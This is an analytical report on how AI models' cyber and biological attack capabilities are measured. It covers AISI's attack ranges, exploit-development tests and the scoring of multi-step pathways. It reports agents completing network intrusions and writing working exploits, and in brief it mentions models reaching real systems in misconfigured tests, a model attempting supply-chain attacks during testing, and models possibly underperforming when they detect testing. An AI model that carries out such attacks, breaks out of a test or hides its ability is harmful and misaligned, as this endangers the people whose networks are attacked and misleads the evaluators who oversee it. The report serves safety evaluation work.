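Testers can run an AI agent through a whole attack repeatedly on a cyber range, so they can compare the number of steps the agent completes with the number of attacks it finishes, which nobody can do for a biological weapon.

AISI reported its early results on two ranges. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines in four sections. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The Cooling Tower range also includes ordinary IT systems that the agent has to get through. On both ranges, AISI arranged the weaknesses in a sequence, and the agent starts with access to the network.

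*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI scores The Last Ones. Each of the 32 steps earns the same credit. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The testers tell the agent whether it has finished the whole attack, but never tell it that it has passed a step.

### Completed attacks so far

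After its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for that version and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* added a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to its target. The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

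| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
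| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview were equally able, and three of their twenty runs succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The rise from three completions to six could also be due to chance. The change on Zero Energy is too large to be due to chance.

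### Whether The Last Ones has a hard step in the middle

The seven unfinished runs of the first Mythos Preview averaged about 18 of the 32 steps, which might mean that they all met the same obstacle just past the halfway point. One way to check is to work out what would have happened if all the steps had been equally hard.

If every step were equally hard, a model would need to pass each one about 96.3 percent of the time to finish three runs in ten, and its failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. The actual failed runs got about six steps further, so failures seem to have come later than they would on a range without a hard stretch.

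The results for Opus 4.6 show a similar pattern. If every step were equally hard, an average of 16 steps would require a success rate of about 95.3 percent on each step. A model with that rate would finish 22 percent of its runs, and it would finish none out of ten about 9 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. Both results fit a range on which the second half is harder than the first, though with so few runs either could be chance. We also can't tell from an average whether the runs stopped at the same place. Seven runs could average 18 steps because they all stopped near step 18, or because some stopped near step 9 and others near step 27.

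A run can also end because the model runs out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still completing more steps as they approached the limit of 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 was one of these, so its average of 16 steps partly reflects where the testers stopped it. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, seems to have reached the limit of its ability. The newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, but short of all 32 steps, which suggests that its unfinished runs were stuck and that more tokens would have helped little.

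Early progress was a poor predictor of how far a model would get. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. A score based only on the first eleven steps would have rated the two models as equal.

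AISI warns that such a curve can't show why a model stalled. The model may lack the skill for one step, or it may be unable to carry out a long plan, in which case it would have stalled at around the same point on any long attack. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate tests of short, self-contained cyber tasks. This makes a general weakness at long tasks somewhat more likely, but those tests may not include the skill it needed at step 12. Testers could find out by starting the model from a prepared point just after the stall, as in the milestone method. If it then finished the attack, the skipped step was probably the bottleneck.

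The range probably has a hard stretch somewhere after the first third, and where it begins depends on the model. The results don't establish that one hard step stopped all the models.

### An industrial section that nobody had reached

The first version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, but an evaluator could easily have picked the wrong bottleneck and concluded that industrial equipment was too unfamiliar for the model. AISI pointed out at the time that, because of where the model got stuck, the failure didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems.

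The newer version finished three of ten runs, so it succeeded in at least 30 percent of the runs that reached the industrial section. If only five runs got that far, the rate was at least 60 percent.

Partial credit gives zero both for a step that a model failed and for a step that it never reached. In the six-step example, the last step would score zero if no attempt got past the fifth. That zero would correctly record what happened, but it would not show how hard the last step was, or that better skill at an earlier, more ordinary step might be enough to complete the whole attack.

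### How much warning the scores gave

On The Last Ones, the average number of completed steps rose before any model completed the attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, also stopped at around step 11. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview completed the first attacks in April. A developer tracking the average would have seen clear progress at least two months before any model finished.

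The average number of completed steps was much less useful for predicting when the first complete attack would happen. It rose by about five steps from November to February. At that pace, it would have reached about 19 in April and 32 near the end of the year. Mythos Preview's average of 22 was only about three steps above that projection, but three of its runs had already completed all 32 steps. A developer who waited to act until the average approached 32 would have acted far too late.

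The average number of steps may even have been more informative than the number of completed attacks. A model that completes one attack in ten will fail all of its ten runs about 35 percent of the time, so Opus 4.6's failure to complete any doesn't show that it never could. Its average of 16 steps was a reason to think it might.

AISI's separate skill tests also gave some warning, but the trends estimated from them were too slow as well. AISI uses these tests to make an estimate like METR's, but for the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

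Those tests have since become too easy to be much use as a warning. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but it failed four of its ten runs on The Last Ones. A model may have many of the skills needed for an attack but not yet be able to combine them reliably over work that would take a human 20 hours.

AISI had the least warning with Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so the completion rate went from zero to 100 percent with no intermediate result among the three models.

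The earlier ranges had shown that attacking ability was rising fast, but they had hardly any defences, so they couldn't show how long stronger ones would hold. It is also harder for testers to list the steps in advance when a network has no planted route. The Astra models received an objective and found their own way to it, forming hypotheses, testing them and building tools. A checklist based on the designer's expected route could have missed much of that progress, just as the milestones in Højmark and colleagues' tests failed to describe the agents' solutions.

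On this evidence, a rise in the number of completed steps is a good reason to start preparing safeguards, but it is a poor guide to how long the preparation can take.

### Turning a known flaw into a working attack

The clearest evidence of a bottleneck comes from exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a way of taking control. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own models on flaws that software makers had already fixed but some users had not yet patched. They describe exploit development as historically the step in such attacks most limited by scarce expertise. In an older analysis they cite, attackers needed a month or more to develop exploits for 16 of 25 such flaws.

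The tests covered 18 flaws in part of the Firefox browser and 21 in Windows. A model could first crash the software to show that it had located a flaw and could trigger it, then try to build a working exploit. The models received the published fix, so the tests measure how well they locate a flaw from a strong clue, not how well they discover unknown ones. A flaw counted as solved if one of three tries succeeded.

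| Software | Model | Flaws triggered | Working exploits | Exploits as a share of flaws triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox (18 flaws) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Firefox (18 flaws) | Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Windows (21 flaws) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Windows (21 flaws) | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 | 44% |

On Firefox, Mythos Preview triggered 1.3 times as many flaws as Opus 4.8 and was about 3.1 times as likely to turn a triggered flaw into a working exploit. It therefore produced four times as many working exploits. Most of the difference comes from the second step, as it did with model B in the six-step example.

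In the Windows results, Opus 4.8 had no working exploits, but giving equal credit for the two steps would hide this. Opus 4.8 would earn 36 percent of the available credit and Mythos Preview 62 percent, so the weaker model would seem to be more than halfway to the stronger one.

A model's score for triggering flaws can also rise a lot with little change in the number of exploits. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, the number of Firefox flaws triggered rose from 2 to 11, while the number of exploits rose from 0 to 2. Someone who knew only that the number of triggered flaws had increased more than fivefold would have learned little about how many attacks were possible.

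The earlier progress did have some predictive value. In several of its Windows attempts, Opus 4.8 built some of the main components of an exploit but couldn't combine them. A close look at those attempts would have given better evidence of what was coming than either the number of crashes or the lack of completed exploits, because they showed partial progress on the hard step itself.

Cost also suggests which steps are hardest. On Windows, Mythos Preview triggered 18 flaws for about $2,200, or about $120 each, and built its eight exploits for $15,700, or almost $2,000 each. But $2,000 is far less than weeks of an expert's time would cost, so a step can remain the hardest and still no longer stop an attacker who has a modest budget.

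Reliability also improved, at least at the earlier step. Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 tries at triggering each Firefox flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on every try for seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. The models got only three tries at each exploit, so the number of flaws exploited at least once doesn't show how often a single try works.

An earlier test found an even larger change. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing flaws in Firefox but had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic reran the experiment as a benchmark for Mythos Preview, the newer model produced working exploits 181 times. The two counts don't give an exact ratio because the set-ups may have differed, but no plausible difference would explain a gap that large.

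A working exploit may be only one part of an attack. Anthropic described the earlier exploits as crude because they worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's usual protections. Xiao and colleagues tested part of Firefox outside the full browser, and their Windows exploits work only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine. They note that a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, none of which they measured.

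The newer model GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit development, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Irregular, an outside evaluator, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model discovered and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and at a lower cost per success. Exploit development no longer looks like a step that stops the strongest models in tests. Researchers disagree about which phase of an attack limits attackers most, and these results can't settle this because they cover only one phase.

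The results also can't show that exploit development was what stopped Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was better both at building exploits and at completing the range, but we would expect that whether exploits were the bottleneck there or a general improvement had raised both.

### From chatbots to agents

Two RAND studies suggest that carrying out AI advice had been a bottleneck for novices in cyber offence. In an earlier experiment, people had eight hours to try capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and could use the leading chatbots of August 2025. Most struggled, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, which even participants with some background in cybersecurity found very difficult. The gain from AI was not statistically significant.

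In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process froze.

The later experiment used newer models, and the agent acted directly, whereas a person had previously read advice and typed commands. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, but it does show how a bottleneck that depends on human skill can disappear when a model takes over the work. The laboratory novices had to handle the equipment themselves because no agent could do it for them.

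The title's claim about novices is an inference, since no novices took part in the second test. It seems reasonable for these challenges because the operators had little to do, though some people would still find it hard to install the agent. Extending the claim to whole attacks would be a mistake, because Opus 4.6, one of the models that solved these challenges, failed all ten of its runs on The Last Ones. Solving the parts separately was much easier than completing a long attack in which each part depended on the ones before.

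Sperisen and colleagues also saw an agent use progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. As the six-step example showed, keeping earlier progress can greatly reduce the number of tries an actor needs. Nobody knows how often real attackers could benefit from this. A test that resets the network before every run can't detect the advantage.

### What the ranges leave out

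The Last Ones and Cooling Tower begin with the attacker inside the network, so a completed run does not show that an attacker starting outside could get in. If one attempt in ten gained entry and 60 percent of those then succeeded, the overall success rate would be 6 percent. The same model could be far more dangerous to an organisation whose passwords had already leaked, because entry would be easier.

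The two ranges also had no active defenders, and agents were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. This makes retries much more useful than they might be in practice. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. On a real network, the first failure could alert a defender, who could then close the route.

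The large token budgets are less of an obstacle to applying the results to real attackers, because many attackers could afford them. AISI puts the cost of a full run at about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. McFadyen and colleagues argue that tests with small budgets can understate what newer models can do, because those models gain the most from extra tokens.

The objection about weak defences applies less to Zero Energy, whose network had separate zones, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated protection on its computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost per successful run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them, and the testers had switched off one of Windows's protective features for technical reasons. AISI had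 also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.

A set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network, which would let it measure the success rate for entry separately.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped to review the design, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. Both statements fit the evidence, because many real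 networks are less secure than Zero Energy and the best-protected ones have security staff, which the range lacked.

These range results show what a model can do alone. They do not measure uplift, and AISI did not test how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. A model might only make a skilled attacker faster, but it might provide nearly all the capability needed by someone who could never have attempted such an attack, provided that its safeguards failed or were absent.

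Some evidence from 2026 comes from outside simulations. AI developers disclosed that models had reached real systems during misconfigured tests. AISI also investigated an incident in its own testing, after an exercise with seven models, two ranges and 122 runs.

The cases in which models got into real systems show that their abilities extend beyond ranges built to be solvable. These cases don't provide a success rate, because the targets weren't chosen to be representative and failed attempts may have gone unnoticed. A model that gets into one poorly protected system by accident may still fail against most others, and getting in is only part of the pathway to serious harm.

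## Whether the hard step can be identified in advance and stays the same

Discounting the easy steps is safe only if evaluators have correctly identified the hard step and it stays hard. In the six-step example, the fifth step was the bottleneck. An evaluator who thought it was the fourth would test models on that step and might dismiss model B, even though it makes success five times as likely.

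A correct judgment about which step is hard can also go out of date. If a new tool raises the success rate of the fifth step from 0.05 to 0.8, end-to-end success rises from 1 to 16 percent. Model A, which helps only with the four easy steps, now raises it to 38 percent. Model A still multiplies the chance of success by 2.4, but it now adds 223 successes per 1,000 attempts instead of 14. A developer who had released model A because the fifth step would stop nearly everyone would have been right at the time, but the new tool would have made the release dangerous without any change to the model.

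### Finding bottlenecks from the cost of past attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the bottlenecks in cyberattacks. They analyzed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and used them mainly to choose seven typical kinds of attack to study. The attempts show where attackers turned to AI, which may not be where they were stuck.

Rodriguez and colleagues identified the bottlenecks from two other sources. They first listed candidates using detailed breach reconstructions by Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. They then asked ten Google specialists in offensive security to estimate, for each phase of 13 high-impact attacks from 2010 or later, how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. They converted the days into dollars and defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounted for at least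 10 percent of the total cost.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The counts add up to 34, so the average attack had between two and three bottlenecks. This is partly because 10 percent is a low threshold. If all seven phases cost the same, each would make up 14 percent of the total and count as a bottleneck. The sample is also so small that removing one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign discovered in 2020, lowers the share for actions on objectives from 18 to 11 percent.

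A bigger problem is that the resources a step takes are a poor guide to how often people fail at it. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven of the 13 attacks, but in some kinds of attack it arguably can't fail and may just take a long time. Rodriguez and colleagues chose their cases for the damage they did or could have done, so the sample leaves out attackers who gave up early and can't be used to find which step stopped them.

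### Asking experts about each step

Another method is to ask experts how likely an attacker is to complete a step with and without AI. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on a single step, in which a criminal group develops malicious software and gets it working on a company's systems. They told the experts to assume that the group succeeds 25 percent of the time without AI. They then presented five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and asked for each one how likely the group would be to succeed if this were the hardest task its AI model could solve.

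The experts' estimates rose to between 30 and 35 percent for models at the time, and to between 40 and 65 percent for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Anterola and colleagues report that models now solve about 93 percent of Cybench, so the second case is no longer far from reality. But the estimate for that case is still only the judgement of a few experts. Seven answered every question, with 15 minutes for each task, and they disagreed widely. Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

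*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extends the method to whole attacks. It divides them into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories. Nine experts studied one scenario, in which a criminal group holds a smaller company's data to ransom. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each step, discussed their reasons and then answered again. This required about 50 estimates per person, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts.

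Across the scenarios, AI helped most with initial access (getting into the network), execution (running malicious code there) and impact (doing the final damage). The gains varied a lot within each category, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

The experts' answers show why that advice is sensible. One expert's figure for an attacker with AI was a third of the figure the researchers had supplied for an attacker without it. Another gave the same estimate however capable the AI was. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's average should have reported more uncertainty, but some hardly did. The simulated experts' probabilities for the ransom scenario were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ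 by more than a factor of ten.

The method also requires some idea of the bottleneck in advance. To save time, the researchers skipped any step they thought attackers already passed at least 85 percent of the time. The product formula supports this choice, because making such a step certain would multiply end-to-end success by at most 1.18. But if the researchers overestimated a step's success rate, the experts cannot correct the error, because they were never asked about that step.

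### Three methods, three answers

The hard steps were different again in tests on cyber ranges. Anterola and colleagues note that on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, the bottlenecks were in moving between machines and getting data out of the network.

| Evidence | What it measures | Phases it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Cost estimates by Rodriguez and colleagues | Effort that a skilled person needs without AI | Weaponization, reconnaissance |
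| Expert estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | How much AI would help attackers | Initial access, execution, impact |
| Range tests cited by Anterola and colleagues | Where AI agents working alone get stuck | Moving through the network, getting data out |

These answers are compatible because each method measures something different. AI may help people most with a step that agents complete easily, and a step that stops agents may be routine for a skilled person. The Last Ones also starts inside the network, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to get in. Anterola and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a difference in scenarios. The experts had considered a ransom attack, whereas the range ends with the takeover of a network, so the range results don't prove the experts wrong.

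Relying on one method of identifying the hard step is risky. A developer who tested only for initial access, because experts expected the largest gains there, could miss the improvement that lets an agent finish an attack. Testing only for movement inside a network could miss a model that helps many more attackers get into one.

### Misjudged laboratory tasks

In biology, the eight-week laboratory trial has been the one good chance to check expectations against a measurement. Beforehand, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) forecast how many novices would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to succeed, or about 9 and 21 people. The actual numbers were 5 and 4.

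The forecast of 12 percent for the internet group could still have been right, since at that rate five or fewer people would succeed in about one trial in ten. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap between the forecast and the result for the AI group, because at the forecast rate of 27 percent, four or fewer people would succeed in about one trial in a million. The forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. The trial is less clear about the relative benefit of AI, and it doesn't quite rule out the 2.25-fold gain that the forecasts implied.

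People also misjudged which tasks would be hard. Experts had thought growing cells would take tacit skill, but it was the easiest of the core tasks. DNA assembly and virus production were harder than the researchers had expected from pilot tests and specialists' advice.

DNA assembly was hard partly because people needed information to choose the right materials. An evaluator who assumed such choices were the easy, written part of the work would have dismissed help with a task that more than four in five people failed. The labels "tacit" and "informational" are therefore poor guides to a task's difficulty until someone has watched novices attempt it.

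Nobody can make the same correction for the later stages of the pathway. In cybersecurity, incident reports and range tests can expose a bad estimate, but Anterola and colleagues point out that deliberate biological attacks are too rare to test estimates for each stage against real outcomes. They also found no published biological study that estimated success at every stage against an explicit baseline and had been validated across companies. A RAND study came closest, but it rated whole plans and gave no success rates for separate stages.

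Smith, Rose and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They say it is unclear which steps are the greatest bottleneck to developing a biological weapon, so they recommend reviewing many specialised biological tools through published research and interviews before choosing a few to test. This costs less than building tests for every tool and doesn't require anyone to guess the bottleneck first. But the review still depends on expert opinion, which was wrong about the laboratory tasks.

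### Bottlenecks that depend on the actor

Even a correct answer about which step is hardest applies only to a particular kind of actor. Suppose a pathway has three steps: planning, hands-on work and one highly specialised task. The success rates below are hypothetical.

| Actor | Planning | Hands-on work | Specialised task | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.25% |
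| Expert | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 7.6% |

The expert's success rate on the specialised task is lower because the expert is attempting something more ambitious. An AI model that raises anyone's planning rate to 0.95 would nearly double the novice's chance of success but would not help the expert. If a second model instead raises anyone's rate on the specialised task to 0.5, the expert would be five times as likely to succeed, with no change for the novice. In a trial that recruited only novices, the second model would appear harmless.

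According to Smith and colleagues, actors with few resources might benefit most from tools that make it cheaper to produce something already known, while well-resourced actors might benefit more from tools that help them design something new. Expected harm also depends on how many actors of each kind there are and how much damage each could do, so the actors who gain most don't always add most to the risk.

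Some experts can do every step and lack only time. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that weaponization took 36 percent of the cost on average, so if AI made it free, a skilled team could carry out about 1.6 times as many attacks on the same budget. The same help might allow someone who can't do weaponization at all to carry out an attack.

Experts may also benefit more than novices from the same model. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, which could explain why AI has helped experts in other studies but did little for novices in their trial. The trial included no experts, so this remains a hypothesis. In cybersecurity, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compared attackers ranging from amateurs to state agencies and found that neither the least nor the most skilled consistently benefited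 more from AI.

### Erosion of the barriers in cyberattacks

At least one cyber bottleneck became much weaker within about a year. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues tested an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges chosen to match the bottlenecks they had found. It solved 11, and its success rate on finding and exploiting flaws was only about 6 percent. They concluded that the model could not give attackers a breakthrough capability. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for 16 of the 39 flaws it was given in the exploit tests described earlier.

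The two tests used different tasks, so the percentages aren't comparable. Still, the change was large enough that a developer who relied on the 2025 result in 2026 would have been badly misled. Rodriguez and colleagues had expected this kind of change and planned to keep updating their list of attacks and bottlenecks, because attackers adapt when AI makes one phase easier. The costs in their table describe work without AI, so they are best read as showing where the barriers were before AI.

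### Erosion of the barriers in biology

The biological evidence is weaker, and much of it concerns what may happen in the future. Anterola and colleagues discuss several developments that could weaken the physical and tacit barriers. The table separates what researchers have shown from what would still have to happen for those barriers to fall.

| Development | Shown so far | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
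| Biological design tools | AI agents have designed 92 small antibody-like proteins that passed laboratory tests | That such designs get an untrained person past the later, physical stages |
| Laboratory automation | AI linked to smart glasses and robots can assist people during experiments | That a machine can do the skilled work for a novice across many different tasks |
| Purchased services | Companies make DNA to order, and some laboratories run experiments for remote customers | How much of a harmful pathway a buyer could complete before a supplier refused |

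Design tools are the most advanced of these, but they mainly affect planning and design, which sceptics already regard as the easier part for AI. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI agents are making these tools usable by people who could not have operated them alone. The agents also let experts try many more designs. In both cases, somebody still has to make and test the result.

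Righetti and colleagues also show how removing one bottleneck can leave a larger one in place. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on current hardware. But the program learned from a public collection of protein structures that took decades and about $12 billion to assemble. If a new tool needs data on that scale, cheaper computing and better programming won't be enough to build it. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, but expect this to vary between biological problems in ways that are hard to predict.

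Automation is more directly relevant to hands-on skill. Novices in the laboratory trial found videos more useful than any single AI model, a weakness that smart glasses could address. A system that watches the work and points out mistakes as they happen would be closer to a teacher than a chatbot is. Such systems exist, but showing that one works doesn't show that novices complete more tasks with it. Olvera noted that existing automated laboratories still depend on experts, and Righetti and colleagues treat the broad automation of laboratory work as a future possibility.

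Buying services could remove the need for skill altogether, since someone else does the work. The obstacle would then be the supplier, who may check the order or the customer and refuse. Righetti and colleagues argue that screening DNA orders and overseeing remote laboratories will become more important as AI lowers the barriers of knowledge and programming skill. How hard it is to get an order accepted depends on rules and on how well companies follow them, so it could become harder or easier within months, and a test of the AI model alone would not detect the change.

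Some evidence suggests that the barriers are not falling quickly. In Anthropic's trials with its own models, the gain in participants' scores for laboratory protocols rose only from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues warn that the samples were small, the changes may be noise, and a model might perform worse if it detects that it is being tested. The trials therefore don't establish that the gains have levelled off or that a barrier is falling.

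### Reassurance with a time limit

From this evidence, Anterola and colleagues argue that the reassurance people take from the weakest link in the pathway is "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". They accept the arithmetic behind it, but say the reassurance holds only while acquisition, formulation and delivery depend on physical access or practised skill. If automation turns part of that work into a problem that software can solve, AI can begin to help with the steps that used to limit the whole pathway.

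The logic is sound, but the evidence doesn't show how much time is left. Anterola and colleagues say the barriers are eroding faster than a fixed model of the pathway implies. That would be true of even very slow erosion, because a fixed model assumes none. They acknowledge that none of the work they cite demonstrates a complete pathway. The evidence is also uneven. Several studies cover design or general laboratory assistance, one surveys experts' concerns, and another, Brent and McKelvey's paper, did not test novices.

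Anterola and colleagues would watch for better design tools, automated laboratories run by AI agents, and easier access to remote laboratories and DNA synthesis. They propose treating a sustained rise in the estimated success rates for the hard stages as a warning sign. However, they found no test that could supply such an estimate for delivery. The belief that delivery remains a barrier therefore rests on assumptions about the pathway, and a change at that stage could go unnoticed.

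Watching for one barrier to collapse could also miss a more gradual change. Suppose that three stages each have a success rate of 0.1, so that one attempt in 1,000 passes all three. If AI made success at one stage certain, overall success would become ten times as likely. If it instead doubled the rate at each stage to 0.2, overall success would become eight times as likely, even though four in five of the attempts that reached each stage would still fail there.

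## How a test can be scored so that the hard step counts

Evaluators can track progress on the hard stages of a pathway only if their scores show those stages separately, and a plain count of completed steps usually doesn't. DeepRed, a set of ten hacking exercises that *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* introduced in April 2026, is scored in a typical way. The researchers took the one intended solution to each exercise from a public walkthrough and divided it into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, getting a first foothold or gaining full control of the machine. An agent's score is the number of checkpoints it passes, so every checkpoint counts the same.

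The researchers tested ten models, with three runs per exercise and at most 60 actions per run. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, completing 35 percent of the checkpoints on average, and no other model completed more than 22 percent. In preliminary tests, no agent finished any of the ten exercises. The researchers left out the most expensive models to limit the cost, so the results don't measure the best that AI could do at the time.

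An average of 35 percent could come from an agent that always gets through the first third of an exercise, or from one that finishes a third of the exercises and gets nowhere on the rest. The researchers' description of the runs suggests that the truth is closer to the first. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 actions, often on reconnaissance, then tended to get lost, and some repeated commands that had already failed. A model could therefore raise its score substantially by being more thorough early on, without getting any better at taking control of a machine. The study reports averages by model and by exercise but not by checkpoint. It also publishes its logs, so an outsider could count how often agents passed each checkpoint.

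Grading can also hide how well an agent does on the hard step. Because people needed up to an hour to grade a run even after practice, DeepRed uses one language model to summarise the log and another to decide which checkpoints the agent passed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best pair of models agreed with human graders at 0.72, compared with 0.78 between the humans. But these figures pool all the checkpoints, so if few runs reach the late ones, an automatic grader could often be wrong about those and still agree fairly well with people overall.

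### Results for each step

The simplest improvement is to report, for each step, how many attempts reached it and what share of those succeeded. Hong and colleagues, for example, reported counts for each step, and without them readers could not see that DNA assembly held back the AI group.

The number of attempts at the hard step matters as much as the pass rate. If four runs reach the step and none passes, the true rate could still be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 40 such runs, the upper limit falls to about 7 percent. Reporting both results as "0 percent" would hide this difference. If no run reached the step, as with the industrial section of AISI's Cooling Tower range, the report should state that instead of giving a rate of zero.

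The main flaw is that evaluators have the least data on the hard step, where they need it most, because many attempts end at earlier steps. The rate can also mislead if AI changes which participants reach the hard step, as may have happened in DNA assembly.

### More marks for harder steps

Evaluators could instead give the hard steps more weight. One principled way is to base each step's weight on the logarithm of its success rate without AI, so that two steps with a rate of 0.5 are together worth as much as one step with a rate of 0.25. In the six-step example, the fifth step would then be worth 65 percent of the credit, and an attempt that failed there would get 20 percent instead of 67 percent.

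Model A, which helps with the four easy steps, would still have a higher weighted average than model B, which helps with the hard one.

| Way of scoring | No help | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every step | 44% | 66% | 46% | A |
| Weights set by difficulty | 13% | 23% | 19% | A |
| Share of attempts that pass the fifth step | 2.0% | 4.8% | 10.1% | B |
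| Conditional success rate at the fifth step | 5% | 5% | 25% | B |
| End-to-end success | 1.0% | 2.4% | 5.0% | B |

Weighting fails here because very few attempts pass the fifth step, so most of the average score still comes from the other steps. If the other five steps had equal weights, the fifth would need about 83 percent of the marks before model B scored higher. A score weighted that heavily toward one step hardly measures partial progress.

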